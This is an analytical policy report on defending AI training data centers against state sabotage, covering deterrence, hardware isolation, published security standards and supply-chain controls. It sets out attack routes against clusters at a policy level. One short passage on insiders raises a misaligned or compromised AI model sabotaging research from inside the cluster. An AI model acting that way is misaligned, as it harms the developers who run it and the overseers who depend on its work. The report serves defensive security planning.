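The two sides of this debate draw on different parts of Cold War history. The superpowers left their cities exposed, an arrangement the ABM Treaty helped preserve, but protected their missiles so that they could always retaliate. The disagreement depends on whether a training cluster is more like a city or a missile. If leaving a cluster undefended makes a state cautious, the cluster resembles a city, and defending it could be destabilizing. But it resembles an unprotected missile if it mainly tempts a rival to strike before it is too late, and defending it should then make both states calmer. The answer could change. Today's clusters are mostly commercial, but one running AI that was recursively improving itself might be both what a rival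 feared most and its most tempting target.

The earlier calculation gives some support to strengthening defenses. A state that would lose 100 from domination and 20 from attacking was willing to attack once its suspicion reached 20 percent, if success was certain. If defenses halve the chance of success, the threshold rises to 20 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 40 percent. The state then needs better evidence before it attacks, so it makes fewer mistaken attacks.

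However, a state that can no longer rely on hackers might use missiles instead. Delaney lists this as a reason for supporters of MAIM to oppose the strictest level of cybersecurity, since a state that can still hack a data center doesn't have to bomb it. Supporters might also put data centers in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. The argument against the strictest security holds only if software sabotage is a real substitute for a bomb. If hackers can delay a training run by only hours or days, leaving a cluster open to them won't satisfy a government that believes it has to stop the project.

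Whichever policy is better in the end, the transition to hardened data centers is dangerous, because a rival has reason to attack before the defenses are finished and an attack becomes harder. The ABM Treaty also limited missile defenses on both sides. A country that leaves its data centers exposed without such an agreement has no assurance that its rival will do the same.

### Which disagreements are about facts, and which are about risk?

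Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and gives his personal odds for each. He thinks it 70 percent likely that China would expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he puts the chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months at 60 percent. If that happened, he thinks it 60 percent likely that the United States would back down. Multiplying gives

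0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 percent.

He describes the 25 percent as the chance that the whole process slows AI development by at least six months. By his definitions, though, a six-month delay requires only the first two claims to be true, which gives 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 percent. The 25 percent is better understood as the chance that China attacks and the United States gives way.

The numbers are one analyst's judgment, and the middle one looks high if it depends on cyberattacks. An effective cyberattack might delay one site for months, but delaying a whole country's AI by six months would probably take physical strikes or a long campaign. Still, the breakdown identifies factual questions on which evidence could change people's minds. These include how much equipment a cyberattack can break, how quickly companies could move a training run, how fast recursive AI improvement would go, and what Chinese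 leaders expect, which outsiders may have trouble finding out.

Even if everyone agreed on those facts, they could still disagree about which outcomes are worth risking. Delaney compares a future in which sabotage leads to nuclear war, one in which it leads to a negotiated slowdown, and one in which China does nothing and the United States develops superintelligence alone. Someone who thinks AI is likely to escape human control unless its development slows might accept a serious risk of war to slow it, while someone who thinks the control problem is manageable would find it absurd to take that risk. People also disagree about how bad it would be to share power with China, which affects how much they would give up for a settlement. Wildeford and Delaney note that MAIM could lock in the current balance of power, and that the United States may not want to give up a possible bid for dominance.

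Both camps have reason to support research on how states could verify what others are doing with their chips. Supporters of MAIM need verification to tell a dangerous project from a harmless one, and Mazarr wants better knowledge of foreign AI programs so that governments are less likely to panic. Hendrycks and Khoja think that states will not hurry to build verification systems without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage would provide one. The threat could equally give states a reason to hide their clusters, because the information that reassures a rival about a cluster would also help the rival attack it.

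## How far does isolating the hardware reduce the threat?

An operator that can't rely on threats to deter a saboteur can still make the attack harder by isolating the hardware, which means limiting what can reach the machines through cables, software updates or technicians' laptops. Each kind of isolation blocks some routes and leaves others open, and most make the cluster slower or more expensive to run.

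### Limiting what comes in over the network

The strictest measure is an air gap, which means the system has no connection to outside networks. It keeps out an intruder working from another country and prevents malicious code already inside from receiving new instructions. Losing contact with the code would especially hinder a covert saboteur, who has to keep the damage within the range of ordinary failures and could no longer monitor the training run. But an air gap does not stop attacks hidden in what people carry in, such as training data, updates and spare parts.

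A less drastic option is a data diode, a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. A common design puts a transmitter at one end of an optical fiber and only a receiver at the other. The right direction depends on the threat the operator wants to block. A diode meant to prevent theft lets data in but not out. A diode meant to protect the cooling system lets temperature readings out, so that staff can monitor them remotely, but lets no commands in. A cluster with only an anti-theft diode would still accept any poisoned data or altered code sent through it.

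Operators can put the building controls and the management controllers on networks separate from the training servers, so that an intruder who reaches the servers can't go on to the pumps or the power switches. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank report, recommends treating the management network as one of the most sensitive in the building, because an intrusion there can spread across the whole cluster. This separation fails if staff use the same laptop or password on both sides.

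Dividing up the training network is much harder. Companies normally contain an intruder by splitting a network into compartments and inspecting the traffic between them. In a training cluster, the chips exchange so much data that inspection could slow the run. The Foundation for American Innovation also notes that the links between the chips have no points where an operator could inspect traffic. An intruder on one training server might therefore be hard to confine there.

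### Protection inside the machines

A root of trust limits what an intruder can do after getting in. The manufacturer signs its firmware with a secret cryptographic key, and the root of trust blocks any firmware that lacks a valid signature. But it will still load firmware that someone tampered with before the manufacturer signed it. It may also load an old, flawed version that the manufacturer once signed, unless the device blocks downgrades.

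Physical cut-outs, such as hard-wired temperature switches and mechanical relief valves, protect the equipment even if attackers control every computer on the site. Many industrial safety systems depend on software instead. Langner points out that these systems have backup parts and checks against faulty code, but were not designed to withstand a cyberattack.

A cut-out may still help an attacker who only wants an outage, since deliberately overheating a rack would shut it down. Cut-outs also don't prevent wrong results, because a chip that produces them doesn't necessarily run hot.

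Confidential computing runs work inside a protected area of the chip. The data stays encrypted until it gets there, so neither the data center's staff nor an intruder who controls the server's operating system can read it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for highly secure AI data centers, describes how others can check such a chip before trusting it, a process called attestation. As the chip starts, it records which firmware it has loaded and signs the record with a key protected by the hardware. Another chip, or a company about to send data, can then verify the record.

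Confidential computing mainly protects secrets. It also gives some protection against corruption, since an intruder outside the protected area can't easily change the model's parameters unnoticed. But attestation shows which firmware is running, not whether the chip's arithmetic is right, so a chip with silent data corruption would pass. Training software altered before the company approved it would also pass. Confidential computing also doesn't prevent an intruder who controls the rest of the server from switching the machine off or withholding data from it.

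Current products also fall short of the design. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code, and that vendors don't claim their commercial products resist physical attacks. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth among priorities for AI security in general, and it would probably rank lower on a list limited to sabotage.

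### How Stuxnet crossed an air gap

The contractors who carried Stuxnet across the air gap at Natanz had permission to be there. In Langner's account, the attackers chose them because their security was much weaker than the plant's, and no guard stopped them from connecting their equipment to the plant's most critical systems. A background check would not have caught them, because they did not know they were carrying malicious code. Discussions of insider threats had focused on disloyal employees and overlooked loyal ones who might bring in such code unknowingly.

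The contractors also carried Stuxnet to their other customers on infected laptops. The code could copy itself only within a local network or by USB stick, but some of those customers had remote connections that linked their internal networks to distant sites, and Stuxnet spread around the world through those connections. An operator can believe it has an air gap when a maintenance company's remote link already connects its network to the outside.

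In August 2010, Iran blocked communication with the servers that the Stuxnet attackers had used to monitor and change the operation. Stuxnet kept running on the instructions it already had, and Langner found that the attackers had no way to stop it. Isolating a cluster that already contains malicious code would likewise remove the attacker's control without stopping the damage.

A training cluster needs deliveries across its air gap far more often than an enrichment plant does. Suppose that each update, data transfer or replacement part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing in malicious code. With 20 deliveries a day, a 65-day run has 1,300 of them, and the chance that at least one is malicious is

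1 − 0.9999^1,300 ≈ 12 percent.

With two deliveries a day, it would be about 1.3 percent. The rates are invented and real deliveries wouldn't be independent, but the example shows that the protection an air gap gives depends on how well the operator checks what crosses it and how willing the operator is to let less across.

The AI itself may also be an insider. Guo and Tomlinson include autonomous AI agents in this category, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model might sabotage research. An air gap doesn't keep such a model out of the cluster, because the model already runs there.

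### What the published standards cover

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposed five levels of security for weights, the parameters a model learns in training, after interviews with 32 experts. Later standards build on these levels. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 4 should stop most routine operations by the leading state hackers. Level 5 should stop most of the few operations that the most capable states make their top priority. It requires a completely isolated network for stored weights and eight independent layers of security, compared with two at level 3.

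RAND said in 2024 that security level 5 was not yet achievable. Some experts thought level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder the most capable states.

The report dealt only with stolen weights and explicitly left out protecting a model's integrity and availability. Many of its measures, such as watching insiders and reducing the amount of software that can reach the weights, would also hinder sabotage. But some could make sabotage worse:

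- Keeping the weights on a few tightly controlled systems gives a thief fewer targets, but it could also leave fewer copies to restore after an attack.
- Level 5 forbids any system for recovering lost encryption keys, so a saboteur who destroyed the keys could make the model unusable.
- Level 5 puts security well ahead of availability. Staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical failure.

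An operator who fears both theft and sabotage would need spare checkpoints and keys at a second site with equally strict protection.

RAND later extended the levels to the research insights behind AI models, again focusing on secrecy. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who was also lead author on the 2024 report, proposed a national program to protect AI from malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft.

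The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is the most relevant to sabotage. It lists integrity and availability among its goals and notes that a state may want to prevent a rival from having advanced AI. It assumes attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It requires an air-gapped network and two people's approval for sensitive commands, and it allows only tested and signed code to run on machines with direct access to the weights.

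All outside data must be screened in a separate staging area. Screening is the weakest part of the defense because, according to the draft, no existing method can reliably detect data poisoned by a sophisticated attacker. Other requirements, such as shielding rooms so that nobody can pick up radio signals from the equipment, mainly prevent theft. This first version also covers only measures that take years to prepare, so it is far from a complete plan for keeping a cluster running under attack.

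Guo and Tomlinson's draft, NIST SP 800-239, gives broader and less demanding advice. They recommend:

- guarding the servers that connect the data center to the outside world;
- monitoring and logging activity throughout the site;
- adopting "zero trust," in which every user, device and program has to keep proving its identity, alongside roots of trust and confidential computing;
- requiring human approval for critical actions;
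- making training tolerant of faults;
- building in security and ways to verify it from the start.

Fault tolerance helps most directly against sabotage because it limits the damage whatever the cause. The draft discusses sabotage by insiders and through tampered hardware but sets no test that an operator could pass or fail. It also leaves out power and cooling controls. A workshop agenda from NIST (2026) includes a session on those controls and a talk on a RAND standard for level 3, so more detailed guidance may be coming.

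There is little public evidence of what AI companies have adopted. Nevo examined version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework and the second version of OpenAI's. For models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, DeepMind planned only level 2, which protects against professional but opportunistic attackers. OpenAI had not committed to specific security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both policies may have changed since, and a company's actual security can be better than its public promises.

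Companies have helped to write the new standard. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues thank security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI, but say that this doesn't imply endorsement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* mentions decision-makers at AI companies among more than 50 participants. The task force wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, which suggests that none has done so yet.

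### What isolation costs a training cluster

Bringing training text into an isolated network would be fairly easy. RAND cites a rumor that GPT-4's training data took up more than 10 terabytes, and a few hard drives could hold that much. Video takes far more space. Guo and Tomlinson note that training often relies on data streamed from outside, which an air gap rules out. A model that learns by using live websites would need copies of them inside the network.

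Isolating the hardware would make training across several sites much harder. Under Thiergart and colleagues' draft, each group of machines with access to the weights has to stay in one building, with an outgoing connection too slow to steal the weights through. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. A normal run at 20 seconds a step exchanges gradients 4,320 times a day, whereas a daily courier would allow one exchange. The draft suggests that some kinds of training might work with daily exchanges, but says that training across distant sites may prove infeasible. A company that can train in only one building would also have nowhere to continue if that building lost power.

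Isolation also slows repairs. Under the draft, someone with the highest level of internal clearance must escort outside technicians at all times. This is manageable for everyday failures but could become a serious problem after an attack. The earlier estimate of five days to repair damaged firmware across a whole cluster assumed 100 technicians on shift at all times. If only 20 escorts are available and each can watch one technician, the work takes 26 days. An operator could reduce this delay by clearing more people in advance, but each would be another potential insider threat.

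It is harder to estimate how much isolation would disrupt frequent changes to the training software. The draft bans interactive programming on machines with direct access to the weights, so an engineer who wants to fix a problem has to test the change elsewhere and get it signed first. If the run has stopped, thousands of chips sit idle in the meantime. The experts RAND interviewed argued most about measures like this, which they expected to reduce productivity and collaboration.

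A site is easiest to isolate if it hardly ever changes. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, describe a purpose-built data center with no networking, fixed software and very few staff. They see "limited upside" in adding security controls to a general-purpose site. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, companies could already build such a site with proven technology, but only for running finished models. Training needs new data and frequent software changes, so far less of that work would fit this design. Nevo therefore suggests starting with small pilot sites that don't train models from scratch, and estimates that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars.

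### How isolation changes the attacker's choices

An attacker will look for the easiest route that remains after the hardware is isolated. Suppose a remote intrusion has a 30 percent chance of success, an attack on the outside power supply has 15 percent and a recruited insider has 10 percent. If isolation cuts the chance of a remote intrusion to 3 percent, the attacker can switch to the power supply and still succeed 15 percent of the time. Isolation has then halved the operator's risk, even though it cut the chance of a successful remote intrusion by 90 percent.

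The outside power supply is an obvious alternative target for attackers because an air gap around the cluster doesn't extend to the utility's substation. A site with its own gas turbines depends on a pipeline instead. An attack on either supply would usually cause an outage, which is easier to notice and recover from than a corrupted model.

Attackers can also work more covertly through suppliers. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that data centers depend on some components made in China, which leaves a lasting opening for tampering. Isolation doesn't remove malicious code already in a part when it arrives, so an isolated cluster depends even more on checking its suppliers.

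Insiders would also become more valuable to an attacker, but isolation would make them easier to identify because fewer people would have access. Suppose investigators find evidence that fits one person 100 times better than it fits anyone else with access. If 2,000 people had access and each was equally likely to be guilty beforehand, that person is only about 5 percent likely to be guilty. If 40 people had access, the figure is about 72 percent. Logs of every visit and every signed change would narrow the list further.

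But finding the person who carried in the code may not identify the government behind the attack. The contractors who carried Stuxnet apparently didn't know they had it, so questioning them might have revealed very little. An air gap can also deprive investigators of evidence, because code that can't contact its makers leaves no trail to their servers. And if the tampering happened at a factory, the suspects include everyone who handled the part.

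In the earlier deterrence calculation, success was worth 10 to the attacker and the chance of a response after correct attribution was 0.4. Suppose isolation cuts the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.1 and raises the cost of an attack from 0.1 to 0.5. The penalty needed to deter the attacker then depends on how isolation affects attribution.

| Cluster | Chance of attribution | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
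| Ordinary | 0.5 | 14.5 |
| Isolated, attribution unchanged | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Isolated, attribution easier | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Isolated, attribution much harder | 0.1 | 12.5 |

With these invented numbers, isolation loses most of its benefit if it badly damages the investigation, but it still helps. An operator can protect that benefit by keeping detailed records inside the air gap, out of an intruder's reach.

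A state that can't get in through the network, an insider or a supplier may still be able to bomb the site. The dispute over MAIM is partly about whether stronger defenses make bombing more likely. But a government considering a missile strike would have to expect the victim to identify it, and the response could be far more severe than to a cyberattack. Isolation therefore does most to deter a state that wants to delay a rival without starting a war.

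## Can supply-chain controls keep sabotage out of the equipment?

An isolated cluster still runs on equipment that other companies built. A supply-chain attack tampers with hardware, software or updates before they reach the user, so it can put a saboteur's code inside the air gap before the cluster starts up. Suppliers can also do harm without tampering, by refusing to sell a replacement to an operator that has lost a transformer.

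### Who makes the equipment

| Equipment | Leading suppliers | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia designs most of them and TSMC manufactures them | Factories in Taiwan |
| Servers | Dell, Supermicro, Foxconn, Quanta | Assembly by Taiwanese companies, with parts from many countries |
| Management controllers | Aspeed | One Taiwanese company |
| Large transformers | Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, HD Hyundai Electric, Prolec GE | Imports and special steel |
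| Backup generators | Caterpillar, Cummins, Rolls-Royce, Rehlko, Mitsubishi | Factories with long order books |
| Cooling units | Vertiv, Schneider Electric, Trane, Carrier | Pumps and electronics from many countries |

All five generator makers that MarketsandMarkets' *Data Center Generators Market* lists as major players are American, British or Japanese. Some are expanding in the United States. Rolls-Royce, for example, is spending $24 million to more than double its Minnesota output of data center backup systems, according to HeavyQuip Magazine's *AI's Power Hunger Is Opening a New Diesel Market Beyond the Jobsite* (2026).

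The United States depends more on imports for transformers. Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, estimated that imports would supply 80 percent of the country's power transformers in 2025. American factories also face a bottleneck because only one US company makes the special steel for transformer cores, according to National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*.

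These lists seem to conflict with the claim by Harris and Harris, in the report that TIME described, that China controls the industry behind most critical data center components, including generators and transformers. The best-known sellers of the finished machines are based elsewhere. But their machines may still contain Chinese parts, such as a circuit board in a generator assembled in Minnesota, so the claim could be right about components even if it is wrong about complete machines.

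### Tampering, switching off and withholding parts

A foreign supplier, or someone who has infiltrated it, might hide malicious code or an altered component in a product, though this takes skill and preparation. The supplier could more easily switch the product off through its maintenance connection, if that connection is working, or refuse to send spare parts after an attack.

Harris and Harris expect China to withhold parts if it thinks the United States is close to superintelligence. They predict that waits for Chinese generators and transformers will "start to lengthen mysteriously." China has used its position as a supplier in a similar way before. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it began requiring licenses to export several rare earth metals and magnets, and some carmakers soon had to pause production.

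Withholding equipment can also help a state avoid blame. When customers already wait more than two years for a transformer, a supplier that adds ten weeks to one order can plausibly cite a copper shortage.

### How long replacements take

In mid-2025, the average wait was 128 weeks for substation transformers, which bring grid power down to a voltage the site can use, according to Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. Generator step-up transformers, which raise the voltage of a power plant's output, took more than 160 weeks in early 2026, up from 143 in 2024, according to Balaraman's Reuters article *Les compagnies d'électricité américaines se démènent pour s'approvisionner en matériel*. High-voltage circuit breakers took 125 weeks in late 2025. The highest-capacity transformers can take up to four years, according to pv magazine (2026).

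Supplies of transformers and other grid equipment are expected to fall well behind demand as early as 2027, according to a Johns Hopkins University study described in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026).

These waits are for new orders, and a company desperate to reopen a data center might get equipment sooner. The study's lead author says data center developers can pay a premium for speed. Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told Power Magazine that there is no shortage and that he could deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approves the drawings. He has a commercial reason to say so, and the magazine found his broader claims difficult to confirm. Even 12 months is longer than five consecutive 65-day training runs.

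Backup generators from the largest makers can take up to 107 weeks to arrive, according to Koppelman, Daldrup and colleagues at Hunterbrook Media. They report that a competitor, Generac, delivers much faster, but Hunterbrook's affiliated investment fund owned Generac shares when the article came out. Generac told Data Center Frontier that it ships packaged units in less than 50 weeks (*Generators, Gas, and Grid Strategy*).

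Losing a few generators would hardly matter at a site with 238 of them, like the one in Project Rainier's plans. An attacker would do better to find a flaw that all the generators share.

### What happened in three supply-chain cases

The SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, is one of the best-documented cases of tampering with software updates. Intruders broke into the systems of SolarWinds, whose Orion software manages computer networks, and inserted a backdoor into Orion while the company's own machines were assembling the program. SolarWinds then signed and distributed the updates as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The attackers exploited only a small fraction of these customers, including about nine US federal agencies and 100 companies.

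The security company FireEye discovered the code in December 2020 while investigating a break-in on its own network. The US government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service the following April. The evidence is strong because outside researchers have studied the code. The case is good evidence that a tampered update can reach well-protected networks, but because the attackers were spying, it is much weaker evidence that such an update could wreck equipment there.

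In September 2024, thousands of pagers that the armed group Hezbollah had given its members exploded in Lebanon, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Both kinds of device had been physically tampered with. The attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and injured thousands. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged in November that he had approved the pager operation, so there is no serious doubt about the tampering or Israel's responsibility.

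The pagers had worked normally for months. Hezbollah had good reason to be suspicious of them, and Reuters reported that it put them through airport scanners when they arrived and found nothing. An AI company has an advantage over Hezbollah because it can buy openly from established manufacturers and ask them about their factories.

The evidence about Chinese inverters is much weaker. Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels or batteries into alternating current for the grid. In May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts had taken apart some Chinese inverters and found communication devices that the product documents didn't mention. Reuters also reported that undocumented devices, including cellular radios, had been found in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. The report relied on two unnamed people, who did not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts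 had found. An undocumented device could be a tool for sabotage, but it could also be a maintenance feature or a leftover from a model for another market.

According to the same Reuters report, someone in China disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, in an incident linked to a commercial dispute between two suppliers. If this account is right, the incident is the clearer warning for a data center, because an ordinary maintenance connection may have been enough to disable the equipment.

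### What each control can detect

An operator first needs to know what it has bought. It can ask each vendor for a bill of materials, which lists the components and software in a product, and record who updates the firmware and who can connect remotely. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), guidance from a US law firm, recommends keeping such an inventory. If someone later finds tampering in one model of controller, the operator can use the inventory to quickly locate every unit.

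An inventory can't reveal a part that the supplier left out. Even honest suppliers may not know everything in their products. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, warns that equipment sold by an American subsidiary may depend on software, updates or technical support from another country.

A sourcing ban keeps suspect equipment out altogether, so the buyer does not have to detect sabotage in it. The ban works only if the buyer knows who is behind the supplier. A ban on Russian software would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because the software was American, and Hezbollah's pagers carried a Taiwanese brand. A ban also leaves fewer suppliers, so it can lengthen the wait for spare parts while reducing the risk of tampering.

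Firmware attestation, in which a device signs a record of the firmware it has loaded, is more precise. For each approved version, the manufacturer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the firmware. The operator's server compares the device's record with this fingerprint. A mismatch would expose firmware altered during shipping or after installation.

This comparison would have missed the SolarWinds attack. The company had unknowingly approved the altered update, so the update's fingerprint would have matched. A separate team could have caught the change by building the program from the same source code on other machines, because the attackers altered it only during the build. But this works only if the manufacturer is honest and shares its source code. A hostile state that controls the manufacturer can approve malicious firmware, and it could also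 build a device that reports a false fingerprint.

Inspectors can take sample devices apart and compare them with the approved design. Suppose someone has tampered with 1 percent of a cluster's 12,500 servers. If inspectors examine 300 at random and recognize tampering whenever they see it, the chance that they find at least one tampered server is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 percent.

If the attacker alters only five servers, the chance of detection falls to about 11 percent. Five servers could not disable the cluster, but they could interrupt the run repeatedly or feed it corrupted results. Inspection is therefore best at preventing widespread sabotage. Its success also depends on the inspectors' skill, since an alteration inside a chip is much harder to see than an extra radio.

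WilmerHale also recommends disabling vendors' remote access by default and testing whether the site can run without outside support. Disabling remote access would stop a supplier from using its normal connection to switch off the pumps. A hidden cellular radio would bypass this control because it doesn't use the operator's network, so the operator would also need to scan for unexpected radio signals.

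A second supplier limits how much of the cluster one company can disable. If half the servers came from another manufacturer and ran different firmware, disabling one half would still stop the training run, but the operator could restart from a checkpoint on the other half at roughly half speed. This works only if the two suppliers are independent. WilmerHale advises operators to look for places where supposedly redundant systems share a vendor, firmware or a substation.

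Spares are the most direct protection against a supplier that withholds parts. Suppose a site has ten interchangeable transformers, each with a 1 percent chance of failing in a year, and a replacement takes 160 weeks. The expected number of failures during that wait is about 0.31. If failures are independent, the chance of two or more is about 4 percent, so one spare covers almost all accidents. But an attacker who broke three transformers at once would leave the site two short even with that spare, so operators who plan only for accidents will buy too few spares for sabotage.

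The next table rates each control on the assumption that a hostile state controls the manufacturer.

| Control | Hidden tampering | Remote switch-off | Withheld parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing ban | Strong if the buyer can identify the maker | Strong | Strong once other suppliers have enough capacity |
| Component inventory | Weak | Helps find known connections | Helps find parts with only one source |
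| Firmware attestation | Weak | Weak | None |
| Sample inspection | Moderate if the tampering is widespread | Can find hidden radios | None |
| Second supplier | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Strong if independent |
| Stock of spares | Weak if the spares have the same flaw | Weak if the spares have the same switch | Strong until they run out |

Switching suppliers is the only control that deals well with all three risks, but some parts may have no other supplier. Attestation is still valuable because most saboteurs don't control the manufacturer and would have to tamper with the firmware elsewhere.

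### Location checks and remote limits on chips

Some American lawmakers want AI chips to report their location to help the government enforce export controls. US law restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers ship them through other countries. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. One shipment can contain 10,000 GPUs, and the US agency that enforces the rules has few staff to trace them.

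One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server at a known place. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is meant to be in Malaysia. If the chip were in Shenzhen, China, instead, the signal would have to travel about 2,600 kilometers each way, so the answer would take at least 26 milliseconds. An answer within 5 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 500 kilometers away. Delaying the answer could make the chip seem farther away, but not closer. The chip signs each answer with a secret key so that another machine can't easily impersonate it.

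Such a check only reports a location. A remote limit can slow the chip or shut it down, which makes it far more useful to a saboteur. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with export controls. The regulator cited American calls for tracking features and claims that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely. It published no technical evidence of a hidden switch in the H20, and Nvidia denied there was one.

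In a blog post that August, Nvidia argued that a built-in switch would be a permanent flaw hackers and hostile states could exploit. It cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found weaknesses in its design, and the project failed.

This is a good argument against a universal switch. Whoever stole the key to such a switch might stop every chip of that model, whereas sabotaging a site's cooling stops only that site. The argument is weaker against a location check that can't change how the chip works, although any new feature that answers outside messages gives attackers something else to probe. An air-gapped cluster couldn't answer those messages.

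The pending Chip Security Act would require location checks. The text from May 2025 gave the government 180 days to require them on chips for export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a revision from that July, would also allow on-site audits or certifications by American companies. An isolated cluster abroad could therefore comply without connecting its chips to an outside network. In June 2026, one sponsor, Huizenga (2026), offered a version that begins with a government assessment of possible methods.

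The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* supports the bill and says that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause the paper quotes only bars interpreting the law as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism," so a manufacturer could still add one voluntarily.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements untested and possibly unworkable. But Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the company later announced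 it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Nvidia's tracking technology.

Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to have a license to operate and to verify it before connecting. An attacker could then stop a training run by blocking the license checks. This risk would be smaller if licenses lasted much longer than the time between renewals. With 30-day licenses renewed weekly, an attacker would have to block renewals for at least 23 days before any chip stopped. This would not help if the attacker could cancel licenses directly.

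### The legal position in late 2026

The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defense bill, and the Senate's version already contains it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The House passed its own defense bill in July, and the two chambers must agree on a final text.

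On December 3, Congress was still considering several chip measures. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of them would pass at up to 65 percent. The bill's location requirement covers exported chips, so it would not directly apply to a cluster in Indiana, but manufacturers might still build the same feature into every chip.

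The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), an executive order of August 26, lets the Energy Department block purchases of foreign grid equipment. (The order is numbered 14420 on the White House's website but 14421 in the Federal Register.) The order covers risks of sabotage, "malicious remote action" and "supply disruption," which closely match tampering, switching equipment off and withholding parts.

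Under the order, the department can block a purchase only if it finds both a connection to a covered country or entity and one of the listed risks. Davis Wright Tremaine names China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela among the covered countries. The department can also order operators to isolate or replace equipment they already have, but it must first consider whether secure replacements are available. The department's detailed rules are due by December 24, but the order already applies to purchases that began after August 26.

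The order lists transformers, inverters, generators and some backup power systems, but not AI chips, servers or chillers. It covers equipment in substations, control rooms and power stations and excludes local distribution, so it is unclear how much of a data center's own electrical equipment it reaches. Texas has a narrower law that focuses on remote access to such equipment, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). That approach addresses the risk of equipment being switched off remotely without making replacements harder to buy.

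Investment rules can keep a rival from gaining influence over a site. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews some foreign purchases of land near military bases. WilmerHale notes that the committee can also review minority stakes in certain businesses if the investor gets a board seat or access to private technical information. Such an investor might learn how a site's cooling works or influence which suppliers it uses.

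European operators have broader duties. The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires data center providers and other important companies to manage security risks from their suppliers. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires makers of connected products to keep a list of software components. Most of the act's requirements are due to apply from December 2027. Neither law bans all Chinese equipment. Lithuania has gone further and barred remote access from China to larger solar, wind and battery installations.

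The American and Chinese governments each worry that the other could use its exports for sabotage, and China also restricts its operators' use of American products. Chinese companies that run critical infrastructure must submit some technology purchases for a national security review, and in 2023 China's internet regulator barred them from buying from the American memory maker Micron. Reuters reported in November 2025 that China had told new state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips.

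### What supplier records can tell an investigator

Good purchasing records can help investigators see a pattern in scattered failures. Suppose a fifth of a cluster's servers have boards from one factory, and all six servers with an unexplained fault are among them. If the factory made no difference, the chance of this would be 0.2^6, or about 1 in 16,000. An investigator who checked 100 suppliers of similar size might expect to find such a match by luck less than 1 percent of the time. This would be strong evidence that the boards were involved, but a manufacturing defect would produce the same pattern as sabotage.

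Records can also show where tampering happened. If the firmware's developer, the board maker, the shipper and the operator each recorded the firmware's fingerprint when they received or released it, investigators could look for where the fingerprint first changed. A change between the factory and the data center would point to someone with access during shipping. If the firmware was malicious from the start, every fingerprint would match, and investigators would have to look at the company that wrote it.

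An operator whose insurance excludes attacks by states could lose its payout if investigators identified a government as the attacker, so it would have a financial reason to leave the attribution unresolved. WilmerHale advises companies to check whether their insurance has such an exclusion and what proof of attribution it requires.

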